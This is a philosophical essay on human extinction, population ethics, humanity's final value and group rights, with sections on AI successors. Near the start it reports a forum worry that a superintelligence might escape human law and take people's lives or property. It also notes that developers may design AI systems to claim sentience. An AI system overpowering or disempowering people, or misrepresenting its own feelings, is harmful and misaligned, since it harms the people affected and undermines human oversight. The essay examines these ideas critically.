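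A forum user, Ian Turner, doubted that the decline would remain peaceful, since people who lost their influence would presumably also lose control over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects us. Turner then asked how such laws would bind a superintelligence, since chimpanzees and dolphins could hardly have made laws to keep people out of their habitats. Barnett's comparison seems too optimistic, because the people who enforce our laws are not vastly more intelligent than everyone else. If Turner is right, living people could lose their lives or property, and their complaints would not depend on the total view.

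### What if nobody is home?

Critics of the case for AI successors usually reply that nobody knows whether the successors' lives would be worth anything to them. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* explains part of why this is hard to know. Developers already optimise many AI systems to seem human, and may design some to arouse empathy or claim to be sentient, so a system's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence.

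The AI researcher Paul Christiano questions the comparison with children. He thinks it is just as reasonable to compare AI systems with corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett answers that even an AI with a dull goal might be conscious and take satisfaction in achieving it, as people do when they buy luxury watches. As evidence, Barnett notes that octopuses and humans probably developed consciousness independently, since their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. This is some evidence that consciousness can arise in very different nervous systems, but weaker evidence that it can arise in computers, because octopuses and humans are both biological.

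Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument for succession. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the ten AI systems in the earlier example have good lives, and otherwise they feel nothing. Their expected well-being is 0.2 × 600 = 120, still more than the 80 of the human life they replace. But if there is also a 15% chance that they suffer as intensely as they might have flourished, the expected value falls to

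(0.2 × 600) − (0.15 × 600) = 30,

and the human life is the better choice. The conclusion thus depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Carlsmith, in *The stakes of AI moral status*, argues that we should take the possibility of AI suffering seriously, partly because of how many AI systems there could be.

There is also a case for waiting. Emre Kaplan, another forum user, replied to Barnett that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and that we are still learning about AI. Kaplan thinks making an excellent future 2% more likely is worth far more than reaching it ten years earlier. Barnett objected that the same caution would have delayed the industrial revolution, but the industrial revolution didn't require the people of the time to have no descendants. If humanity continues for another few centuries, people can still choose to have fewer children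 once they understand AI consciousness better, whereas they can't reverse an extinction. So even someone who accepts the total view and expects AI systems to flourish has a good reason not to want humanity to die out soon.

Many people would not want conscious successors to exist. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 69% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported banning sentient AI, and 38% supported giving it legal rights.

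### How people judge extinction in experiments

Both sides of the dispute about neutrality appeal to common intuition. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found that participants thought it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones, rather than seeing the creation of new people as neutral.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, doubted that participants were thinking only of the new person. They may also have considered the joy a happy child brings its parents, or the burden an unhappy one places on society. In an Unjournal evaluation of the paper, Stijn Bruers expressed only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because their answers may depend on which populations they are comparing. Participants also made other judgements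 that are hard to defend, such as preferring to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the rest and so raised average welfare. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to total welfare.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, addressed neutrality more directly by asking 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. In the same survey, 78% said human extinction would be bad. People who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

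Their main experiments tested Parfit's prediction about how most people would compare extinction with a catastrophe that left survivors. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues classified participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%. The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions.

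| Version | What participants read | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | It kills nobody but leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | The basic version, with a prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
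| Utopia | If humanity survives, it will have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction was correct, since fewer than a quarter of participants in either country agreed with him in the basic version. Many more agreed when they thought about the long-term future, especially if it would be very good. This doesn't clearly support the argument from additional lives, because the utopia version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and they may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the missing happiness.

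People who already worked on existential risk or gave it priority were much more concerned about the future. Of 28 participants who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version. The wider public sees extinction as one problem among several. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 American and Chinese participants, who wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

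The sterilisation version is the closest to a peaceful extinction, because nobody dies in the catastrophe. In Britain it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States the increase was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Going from no catastrophe to 80% sterilised affects four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%, so participants who counted only the harm to those sterilised should have judged the first difference greater. Nearly half the British participants and over a quarter of the Americans answered otherwise, so something else probably mattered to them, perhaps the lives that would never begin, the end of the species, or the thought of growing old in a world without young people.

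But the people in that version lose the ability to have children against their will, which would violate their rights if someone had caused it. A test of how people judge a peaceful extinction would have to describe a population that could have children and freely decided not to, and Schubert and colleagues did not test that case. They did ask the participants committed to reducing existential risk to compare a "painless extinction" with a catastrophe that killed half of humanity but allowed it to recover. However, a painless extinction is not necessarily voluntary.

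## Does humanity have a value that calls for its preservation?

Someone who thinks it is neutral to add happy people can still regret the end of humanity. Many people would be sorry if tigers died out because they think tigers are worth having in the world, and few of them are thinking of the happiness that unborn tigers would have had. In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Frick similarly argues that humanity has *final value*, which is the value something has for its own sake rather than for its usefulness to anyone. He rejects the argument from additional lives.

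A value that calls for humanity's preservation would give people an impersonal reason to keep the species going, much as Feinberg's custodians have a duty to repair the Taj Mahal but don't owe that duty to the building. A peaceful extinction could then be a terrible failure without violating anyone's rights.

### The argument from final value

Frick's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake.
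2. Anyone who responds properly to something of final value has some reason to help sustain it.
3. Humanity can last only if each generation has successors.
4. So the members of each generation together have some reason to ensure that another generation follows.

Frick supports the first step by pointing out that human beings can use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and enjoy art and music, acquire scientific knowledge and have a sense of their own history. He compares humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and whole cultures, which many people already consider worth preserving for their own sake.

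The second step draws on Scheffler, who finds it hard to understand how someone could value things yet, in general, see no reason to sustain them. Suppose a man says he values his village's medieval church. The roof is about to collapse, the repair would cost him nothing, and he doesn't care whether anyone does it. We would probably doubt that he values the church.

Frick also relies on G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A woman can sensibly say that she will value her kettle until a better one comes along, but she can't say this about something she *cherishes*, because cherishing means caring about that particular thing and not just about how much value it contains. She may cherish a cathedral as the particular valuable thing it is, or a ring because it was her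 grandmother's. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing the essay, notes that the bias is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify a replacement.

It is harder to say what justifies the bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three answers, existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism, and argues that the last can solve problems with the other two. Object-affecting conservatism resembles a person-affecting view. On this view, burning a painting is a loss to that painting, but a better painting that nobody ever paints loses nothing. Similarly, the end of humanity would be a loss to humanity, but a superior species that never existed would lose nothing. Feinberg would object that a painting has no good of its own, so nothing can be a loss to it.

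Another doubt is that some valuable things ought to end. People who love a string quartet don't want the last movement to go on forever. Frick's argument works only if humanity is more like a forest or a language, which has no natural end. That seems the better comparison for a species whose members keep starting new things, though Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, and a story can have a good ending.

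### Lenman's two objections

In 2002 the philosopher James Lenman raised two difficulties for the claim that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, that humanity lasts longer. If it is good to have more human beings spread over time, it should also be good to have more of them at once. And if it matters that there are human beings in the distant future, it should matter just as much that there were none in the distant past, yet hardly anyone regrets that no humans lived alongside the dinosaurs.

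Frick rejects an assumption behind both objections, that the right response to something valuable is to want as much of it as possible. Promoting a value means bringing about more of it, but people can also cherish, protect, respect or savour a valuable thing without wanting more things of the same kind. Someone who cherishes Venice, for example, wants it to survive the floods but need not want a second Venice.

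A person who cherishes humanity can rank futures differently from the total view even when the number of lives is the same. Suppose humanity could have ten billion members in each of 100 generations, or one billion in each of 1,000 generations. Either way, a trillion people would live. If they are equally happy in both futures, then on the total view the two futures are equally good. A person who cherishes humanity has a reason to prefer the second, because humanity lasts ten times as long.

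Cherishing also explains why the future matters more than the past. We can protect only things that exist, and only from future harm. A man may dread his wife's death without wishing that she had been born a century earlier. Lenman's second objection relies on the same symmetry between past and future that the Roman poet Lucretius used to argue that nobody should fear death. Most people have found Lucretius's argument clever but unconvincing, and Lenman's objection seems no stronger.

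Finneron-Burns raises a further problem in *‘Humanity’*. If "humanity" means all human beings together, there can be only one humanity, so the claim that we need not want more must be about individual humans. But if respecting the value of humans never requires us to create more of them, it permits us to create none and let the species end. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx, which survives if people look after it. Someone who wants to preserve a forest doesn't have to plant a second one, but must replace some of the trees that die.

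The forest comparison helps Frick more than it harms him. A forester has to replant to preserve a forest but doesn't have to make it denser, and doesn't need to know exactly how many trees make a forest to know that zero is too few. But the comparison also limits what the argument can support. A forest that shrinks by half is still there, and even a humanity of 140 million could have universities, orchestras and moral arguments. So final value gives people little reason to object to a long population decline unless it threatens to become irreversible.

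### How much the value can demand

Frick claims only that there is *some* reason to ensure humanity's survival. He leaves open how strong that reason is and how much people should sacrifice for it, but he says it can be defeated. It would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if our descendants' lives were not worth living. He thinks we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not to "grimly soldier on".

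Governments tax people to maintain cathedrals, which have final value, and a country that let all of them collapse to save a few pounds per person would deserve criticism. Humanity is presumably worth more than any cathedral, since it includes everyone who could build or admire one. A generation may therefore share a reason to preserve humanity, but that reason, like the fishing town's reason to run a lifeboat, need not give any one person a duty. It more easily supports modest measures, such as storing eggs and sperm so that a later generation can change its mind.

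Frick also leaves open what it would take for humanity to survive. He imagines generations of people who don't know that anyone lived before them, so each starts from scratch. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

Finneron-Burns adds three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys people's ability to reason, so nobody can speak a complex language or make music. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. She concludes that humanity has ended in all three, because she defines it as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

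Her verdict is plausible for the virus but odd for the dictatorship. Prisoners in a labour camp write poems and share bread, so it would be strange to tell them that humanity was extinct. It seems better to say that humanity still exists there but we have lost much of our reason to prolong it, a possibility she also considers when interpreting Frick. The distinction matters in practice because a dictatorship, unlike extinction, can end.

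### Weighing humanity against bad lives

If humanity's survival has value of its own, we should be able to ask how many bad lives that value could compensate for. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that this question has no good answer. He objects to any view that counts some further value besides the welfare of future people, including Frick's view, Scheffler's later appeal to the value of humanity itself, and Kaczmarek and Beard's appeal to past sacrifices. He prefers to count welfare alone. Extinction in his examples can be peaceful, with the last generation living out their lives and the species ending in about 2200.

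Fanciullo starts with a future in which everyone is miserable and nothing can improve. Extinction would surely be better. Anyone who denied this would have to believe that humanity was valuable enough to justify endless generations of suffering. He thinks that most defenders of an added value would also prefer extinction to a future in which every life was just barely not worth living.

Between such a future and one in which every life is barely worth living, there are many intermediate cases. Suppose there will be 1,000 more people, each with a well-being of 1 or −1, and let *H* be the added value of humanity's survival. With 500 people at each level, total welfare is zero. Each time a good life becomes a bad one, the total falls by 2. After *k* such changes, survival is better than extinction only if

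*H* − 2*k* > 0.

If *H* is 2 or less, the first change is enough to cancel humanity's value, which is then no greater than the difference made by one person's slightly better life. If *H* is 300, survival remains better until 150 lives have changed, but Fanciullo can find no principled way to choose 300 over 200 or 700.

A defender might say that the mixed futures and extinction are incommensurable, like the student's careers in law and music. Fanciullo replies that if the future with only bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a first point at which the mixed futures become definitely worse, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary. One could place it where the last good life disappears, but a single barely good life among countless bad ones hardly seems enough to make such a difference.

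Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown the added value to be unreal. There may be a fact about its weight that we can't discover. His objection also applies to many ordinary judgements. A doctor may break a promise to save a life but not to save two minutes, and nobody can derive the exact number of minutes at which breaking it becomes permissible. Even someone who counts only welfare has to decide how much pain outweighs a given pleasure. If we can't say exactly how much of one thing outweighs another, that is a weak reason to think that one of them has no value.

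Fanciullo's later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), offers a way to avoid the trade-off. It distinguishes outright value views from conditional ones, on which humanity has its additional value only if some condition holds, such as its members having lives worth living. He argues that many conditional views escape the recent attacks, though they still face a challenge. Failing to meet a condition can remove even a very large value. An athlete who fails a drug test by a tiny margin loses the whole medal, but that doesn't mean the medal was worth only that margin.

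This conflict does not arise in the peaceful extinctions that are hardest to criticise, because the people in them have secure, pleasant lives and their children probably would too. If creating happy people is neutral, humanity's final value would be the main impersonal reason left for having those children, and no miserable lives would weigh against it.

### Is reason or excellence what matters?

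Frick's list of human abilities suggests a simpler view, on which reasoning itself is what has value and extinction is bad because reasoning would stop. Owen Clifton examines this idea in a 2025 paper, *Does the Value of Rational Activity Explain the Badness of Human Extinction?*, whose abstract Queen's University has published. He first repeats two objections to the utilitarian view. The first, from Narveson, is that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. The second is that a very large dystopia could contain more total happiness than a small utopia, yet people care about postponing extinction for the sake of the utopia and not the dystopia.

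Clifton argues that similar objections to the rational activity view are even stronger. We have reason to help people become rational, for example by educating them, but not to create rational people. Dystopia also looks like a greater problem for this view. Misery reduces total happiness in a police state, but it needn't reduce the amount of reasoning, since informers, censors and their victims all have to think hard.

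These objections are strong against anyone who wants to maximise reasoning. They are weaker against Frick, who doesn't say that we should produce as many reasoners as we can. A person can cherish a species partly because its members reason, just as she can cherish an orchestra for its sound without wanting it to play constantly.

Other philosophers emphasise achievement. *Perfectionism*, as Mogensen describes it, is the view that excellence in fields such as art, science, politics and sport has intrinsic value, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Parfit described people who think extinction would be terrible because humanity's highest achievements are still to come. But a perfectionist could also welcome an early end if later generations would lower humanity's average excellence. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up, and gives the example of Francis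 Ford Coppola, whose film career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. Similarly, if three generations each score 90 for excellence, a comfortable, idle fourth that scores 40 lowers the average from 90 to 77.5.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has suggested that the first ascent of a mountain is worth the most and later ones progressively less. If so, humanity might eventually run out of great things to do for the first time. A perfectionist who accepts this would not mind if humanity stopped at its peak, and might prefer that to an eternity of contented mediocrity. This view seems to describe poorly what most people value in humanity. They don't think a village should die out because it will never produce another Bach, and they would miss ordinary human life as well as the masterpieces.

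### Jonas's duty that there be a humanity

Hans Jonas went further than Frick, holding that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older ethical theories had taken the human future for granted, but modern technology had given people the power to end it. He saw that a Kantian test of consistency could not forbid this, because someone can consistently will the happiness of the present generation even if it means there will be no later ones. He admitted that it was hard, perhaps impossible without religion, to prove that we have no right to make that choice, and for the time being he treated the duty as an axiom.

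In his main work on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas tries to prove that humanity has a duty to continue existing. He bases this duty on our responsibility to the *idea of Man*, which requires that there be people in the world to embody it, rather than on the rights of future people. Like Feinberg, he thinks that nobody has a right to be born. In his view, it is debatable whether an individual may commit suicide, but humanity may not. On this account, Feinberg's ascetic converts would violate a duty without violating anyone's rights.

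The proof begins with purposes. A hammer has a purpose only because people gave it one, but a stomach serves the purposes of the animal it belongs to, and living things strive to go on living. Jonas thinks that a world containing beings with purposes is better than a world without any. Human beings can also recognise the value of other things and take responsibility for them. He concludes that their first responsibility is to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, observes that social relations are secondary in Jonas's thought, which traces obligation to humanity's biological place in nature.

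Two steps in the argument are doubtful. First, the fact that living things strive to survive doesn't show that anyone ought to help their kind survive, since smallpox viruses and tapeworms multiply too. Second, the ability to take responsibility seems valuable mainly because someone or something needs looking after. If everyone had died peacefully, no human being would need protection. Animals might still need it, for instance from an asteroid, but that would be a reason to want a capable guardian, which need not be human.

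Jonas's argument for caution is more persuasive. He held that nobody may gamble with humanity's whole existence, however much they might gain. A generation that found his proof unconvincing could still accept this rule, because in choosing to die out it would be relying on its own judgement that nothing of value would be lost, and humanity could not be replaced if that judgement were wrong.

### Could AI successors carry the value on?

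Humanity may matter because of what it can do, but AI systems might be able to do the same things. After the last person dies, conscious machines could write symphonies, argue about justice and study human history. The philosopher Toby Ord, like Bostrom, defines "humanity" broadly enough to include such machines. Derek Shiller goes further. As Finneron-Burns reports, he argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for them.

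Cohen's idea of cherishing is the best reply to this argument. The qualities that make a thing valuable can differ from what we care about when we cherish it. People may love a friend for her wit and courage, but they wouldn't exchange her for someone wittier and braver. Likewise, humanity's reason and art may explain why it is worth cherishing without making an equally gifted species an adequate substitute. The reply requires people to care about humanity in particular, but it doesn't require humans to be better than machines. Because this bias toward humanity isn't absolute, the reply doesn't settle how much better machines would have to be to outweigh it.

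If humanity is the particular thing it is because of its history, AI systems could continue at least part of that history. Frick's forgetful generations are biologically human but have never heard of Homer, Newton or the abolition of slavery. AI systems that had learned from human books could know all of this and regard themselves as its heirs. Anyone who thinks the forgetful people have lost much of humanity should probably accept that such AI systems would keep some of it.

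But history is more than a store of knowledge. Human beings begin as helpless babies, depend on their parents, get hungry and tired, fall in love, grow old and know that they will die. Much of their art and morality is about these things. A machine might describe a mother's fear for a sick child perfectly without having had a child or a body that could fall ill. If the value lies in this form of life, an AI system could not continue it, even if it kept a record of it.

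Many people will feel that it has to be human beings who reason, paint and flourish. Finneron-Burns agrees, and appeals to the British philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. Whether humans or robots do these things may make no difference from the point of view of the universe, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own species. She concludes that a world of intelligent machines without people would be no better than human extinction. Her premise doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since people who care most about their own kind can still think that a world with flourishing machines is better than an empty one. Her appeal to kinship also has the same limit as Panickssery's, since it gives a generation that no longer feels that kinship little reason to preserve humanity.

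In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to preserve humanity. If runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they would want artificial successors to preserve as much of that value as possible.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to replace her dying daughter by learning to imitate her. They imagine humanoid robots that each copy a person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. Engineers would load the robot with memories in the form of stories, images, sounds and smells, rather than scan the person's brain. Machine learning would help select the traits that all the robots should share, such as rationality and an aversion to harming others.

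Such robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that they would preserve only part of what is valuable about human life, but think they would have a value somewhere between intrinsic and instrumental. The robots could behave morally, even sacrificing themselves for others. If life had been destroyed, they might also restart it from chemicals and guide evolution towards beings like us.

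Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the effort of creating AI successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He grants that a responsible society might also want an insurance policy, but doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. Few people would want to live extra decades as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they wrote brilliant books, if nobody would ever consciously read them. A planet of machines that made endless progress in chess, science and ethics would be similarly empty if no one were aware of any of it. Erler thinks there would be much stronger reasons to create conscious successors.

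His sleepwalker example is convincing about achievements, which seem to need someone to appreciate them. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the robots could bring conscious life back. A seed bank has no experiences either, but it would be very valuable after a catastrophe that killed every plant.

However, the insurance argument doesn't apply well to a peaceful extinction, because Lavazza and Vilaça assume that people can't save themselves, whereas in a peaceful extinction they could do so by having children. A museum is prudent to make good copies of its paintings in case of fire, but it misunderstands the purpose of those copies if it then lets the originals rot because the copies are safe.

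Lavazza and Vilaça also borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that humanity's importance depends on what else exists. For Kahane, a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its domain. If life on Earth is the only valuable thing in the universe, it has enormous cosmic importance, and humans have the largest share. Suppose human life is worth 100 and nothing else is worth anything. If humans then build conscious machines whose lives are worth 900, the human share of all value falls from the whole to a tenth. By this measure, the more value our successors added, the less our disappearance would matter. Yet the loss would still be 100, and someone who cherished humanity would have as much reason to regret it as before.

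## Can humanity as a whole hold a right to continue?

Even if humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, people may not owe its preservation to anyone. But someone who feels that a peaceful extinction would violate a right could say the right belongs to humanity itself. The group would then be the victim, even if no living, dead or possible person had a complaint.

A *group right* is a right that a group holds as a group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes such rights from those that individuals have because they belong to a group. If a librarian wrongly turns a student away from the university library, he infringes her right, not the university's. By contrast, a nation's right to govern itself, if there is one, belongs to the nation and isn't just the sum of its citizens' rights to run their own lives. Every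 human being has a right not to be killed, but that doesn't make it a right of humanity.

There are two main models of group rights. Jones calls a right "collective" if the members hold it together, and "corporate" if the group holds it as an entity with its own moral standing. Many writers use "collective" for both, so "joint" is a clearer name for the first kind.

### A right that people hold together

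The most influential account of joint rights comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He thinks a person has a right if some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. A group has a joint right if it meets three conditions:

1. The interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty.
2. These are interests that people have, as members of the group, in a public good, meaning one that all of them can enjoy without using it up.
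3. No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

Jones gives the example of pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic. Suppose a network of safe walkways would be worth 1 unit to each pedestrian and cost the city 50,000 units. One pedestrian could hardly demand it, but 80,000 might have a joint right to it.

Humanity's survival seems to meet Raz's conditions quite well. If Scheffler is right, most people have an interest in others living after them. Survival is also a public good, because Ana's benefit from having successors doesn't reduce Carl's. Carl's sadness about extinction is too slight to oblige anyone to have a child, but billions of people might share it.

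However, people can normally waive their rights. If Ana tells Ben to keep the hundred dollars she lent him, he does nothing wrong by keeping it. Likewise, if everyone alive jointly holds a right that humanity continue, and they all freely agree to have no children, they waive that right, so their childlessness doesn't breach it.

One could reply that some rights can't be waived. Philosophers who hold the choice theory of rights would find this odd, because they think a right is control over someone else's duty. Raz's interest theory leaves more room for it. Many countries, for example, don't let factory workers sign away their protection against unguarded machinery, because employers would press the poorest to sign. But if everyone has decided in fair conditions to remain childless, they face no comparable pressure for an unwaivable right to protect them from.

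The philosopher Adina Preda discusses another limit on joint rights in *Group rights and shared interests*. The members of a group can't jointly hold a right against themselves, because each of them would then have a right against herself. A joint right can therefore bind only outsiders, as when a linguistic minority claims schools from the majority. Humanity has few outsiders. A joint right might forbid aliens from sterilising us, and perhaps AI systems if they can have duties, but nobody sterilises us in a peaceful extinction.

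If people disagree about extinction, those who want humanity to continue might claim a joint right against those who don't. Preda considers a similar claim by speakers of a minority language against members of the minority who have stopped using it. She points out that this would be a right of some members against others, and no longer a right of the whole group.

Raz's account could make such a right alarmingly strong, because he lets the number of people who share an interest add to its weight. Suppose humanity will survive only if a million women each have a child they don't want, which would make each of them worse off by 30 units. Survival would benefit each of a billion other people by 10 units. The total benefit is 10 billion units and the total harm is 30 million, so the benefit is more than 300 times the harm. On Raz's account, the billion might then have a right that these women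 bear children. But people usually appeal to rights to protect individuals from being outweighed by the combined interests of others.

The legal theorist Denise Réaume would reject the claim. She thinks groups can have rights to goods that people can enjoy only by taking part in them together, such as a common language. But she denies that such rights justify forcing reluctant members to take part, because the burden would be too great. Pregnancy and two decades of childcare are a far heavier burden than speaking a particular language.

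Preda also doubts that shared interests add up to a joint right. When an orchestra plays a symphony, the different parts combine into something that no single instrument could produce. People who share an interest are more like an orchestra playing one note, which gets louder but remains the same note. Many people's interests may justify a duty to build cycle paths, but she thinks it more plausible that each cyclist has an individual right to a fair share of public resources. Similarly, each person who wants humanity to continue would have an individual claim to a fair share of help.

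Finally, a joint right belongs to the particular people who share the interest, so the holder changes whenever someone is born or dies. Jones thinks this makes little practical difference as long as the members' interests stay much the same. But in a slow decline, each generation might care a little less than the last about having successors. The joint right would then weaken and eventually disappear without anyone having waived it.

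### A right that belongs to humanity itself

A corporate right, meaning one held by a group as a whole, could be violated even if every member consented. If a hospital charity's members and trustees all voted to divide its endowment among themselves, they would still be taking money that belongs to the charity. If humanity is a similar entity, it might have a claim to new members even if everyone alive preferred to have no children.

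Anyone who defends such a right has to explain how humanity can hold rights. On the choice theory, a right-holder must be able to make decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company or church can do this, because it can form beliefs and goals that aren't simply those of its members, and act on them. Humanity has no comparable way of making decisions. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states with conflicting interests.

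The interest theory allows more groups to hold rights. The legal philosopher Dwight Newman thinks that groups as different as churches and hockey teams have interests of their own. A group's interest can also differ from a member's. In Jones's example, a football club that wants to win may have an interest in dropping a player who badly wants to stay in the team. Similarly, humanity might have an interest in continuing even if none of its members shares that interest. But Newman's groups are committed to central values, and it is hard to name any that all of humanity is committed to.

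Giving humanity a way to make decisions would not solve the problem. Suppose it held a referendum in which every adult voted to let the species die out, and later generations confirmed the vote. If humanity can decide anything, it has surely decided this, and so has waived its right to continue. If it can't decide, the right has to rest entirely on an interest in surviving that goes beyond the interests of its members.

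The charity seems to have such an interest, but mainly because its patients would lose their care if it closed. If the disease it treated had disappeared, its members could close it and pass the money to another cause without wronging anyone. In humanity's case, the people outside the present membership who might lose by its end are the dead and the unborn. In 1790 the Irish statesman Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. On this view, the living are trustees who can't dissolve the partnership by themselves.

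But the unborn partners will exist only if the living have children, and the dead seem to have at most a weak claim that anyone should. If neither group has a sufficient complaint, it is hard to see how a partnership that includes them could have one.

The defender could instead accept what the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović calls *value-collectivism*, the view that a group can have value apart from what it contributes to its members' well-being. Humanity's survival might then matter enough to justify a right even if it benefited nobody. Michael Hartney and others hold that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. Even Newman, who defends corporate rights, thinks a group's demands on its members are legitimate only if they serve those members' interests. A right to force unwanted parenthood on people who would gain nothing from it would not meet that condition.

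Somebody would also have to speak for humanity. A guardian can represent a baby in court because the baby has interests of its own, such as food and safety. A guardian for humanity might have to oppose every living person. Jones reports the common fear that a conservative elite within a group will use the group's rights to control everyone else. This fear is greatest when members can't easily leave, and nobody can leave humanity.

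International law has a limited model of such representation. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the resources of the deep seabed belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. Le Bris, in *The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration* (2017), discusses proposals to extend this arrangement to the atmosphere and genetic resources, or even to create a world government. She warns that a body claiming to embody all of mankind might serve the ambitions of whoever controlled it. The Authority's task is much easier to justify, because it manages minerals for people's benefit and doesn't tell anyone to have children.

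### Species, institutions and the word "humanity"

Feinberg thought that only beings with interests can have rights, and he applied this principle to groups. An elephant can want water or fear a hunter, but the elephant species can't want or fear anything, since it is only a collection of animals with some important traits in common. Feinberg agreed that preserving a species can matter more than preserving one animal. But he thought we owe it to future human beings to preserve species, because we live on the planet only temporarily and should look after it for those who come next.

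This explanation doesn't apply to our own species, because if humanity dies out, there will be no future human beings to whom we could have owed its preservation.

Feinberg did allow that churches, companies and states have rights. Unlike a species, an institution has a charter or constitution that defines its offices, and particular people fill those offices. If a state has a right to collect taxes, certain officials have the right to demand the money. Feinberg saw no need to imagine a "superperson" called the State. He thought the interests of the United States, for instance, consist of the interests of its members.

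Humanity has no constitution or officers, so by Feinberg's standard it is more like the elephant species. A world government could supply both, but it would not create a right to continue that held even if everyone consented to extinction. Humanity organised in this way would still have only the interests of its members, so it would have no interest in another generation if none of them did.

Many people who write about extinction nevertheless speak of humanity as something more than its members. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns remarks that it "almost seems like some corporate entity". Her example is *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord describes human cooperation as forming something greater than ourselves and worries that extinction would destroy our potential. When she wrote the paper, Finneron-Burns expected to live about 43 more years, and she was unlikely to make a scientific discovery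 or sing at the Royal Opera House in that time. The potential that concerns Ord therefore doesn't really belong to her or any other particular person, but to something that would remain the same if entirely different people took our places.

If humanity as a whole held a right to continue, we would need to know what counts as continuing. Bostrom's and Ord's broad definitions would allow AI successors to satisfy the right after the last human died, but Finneron-Burns's definition would not, because it requires human bodies. Two people could therefore agree that humanity has a right to continue and still disagree about whether a peaceful extinction would violate it.

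Finneron-Burns also points out that if humanity is separate from individual people, its good can conflict with theirs. Deep cuts in consumption might lower the risk of extinction from climate change, but they would make people now alive worse off and could cause suffering. She is unsure whether humanity's value could outweigh that suffering. If humanity had a right to continue, its claim would be stronger, because people would then have a duty to it to make those cuts.

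### French speakers in Quebec

Philosophers have debated a similar question about cultures. Quebec, a mainly French-speaking province in mostly English-speaking Canada, passed a law in 1977 to protect the French language. The law required most children of French speakers and immigrants to attend French-language schools if their education was publicly funded, made larger companies operate in French, and restricted commercial signs in other languages.

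The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended the aim of such laws in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. He wrote that policies for a culture's survival "actively seek to create members of the community" by making sure that future generations also identify as French speakers, so they do more than serve people who already want to speak French. He thought a liberal society may pursue this goal as long as it respects fundamental rights, such as life, liberty, free speech and religious freedom, and that it may restrict lesser privileges, such as choosing the language of one's shop sign.

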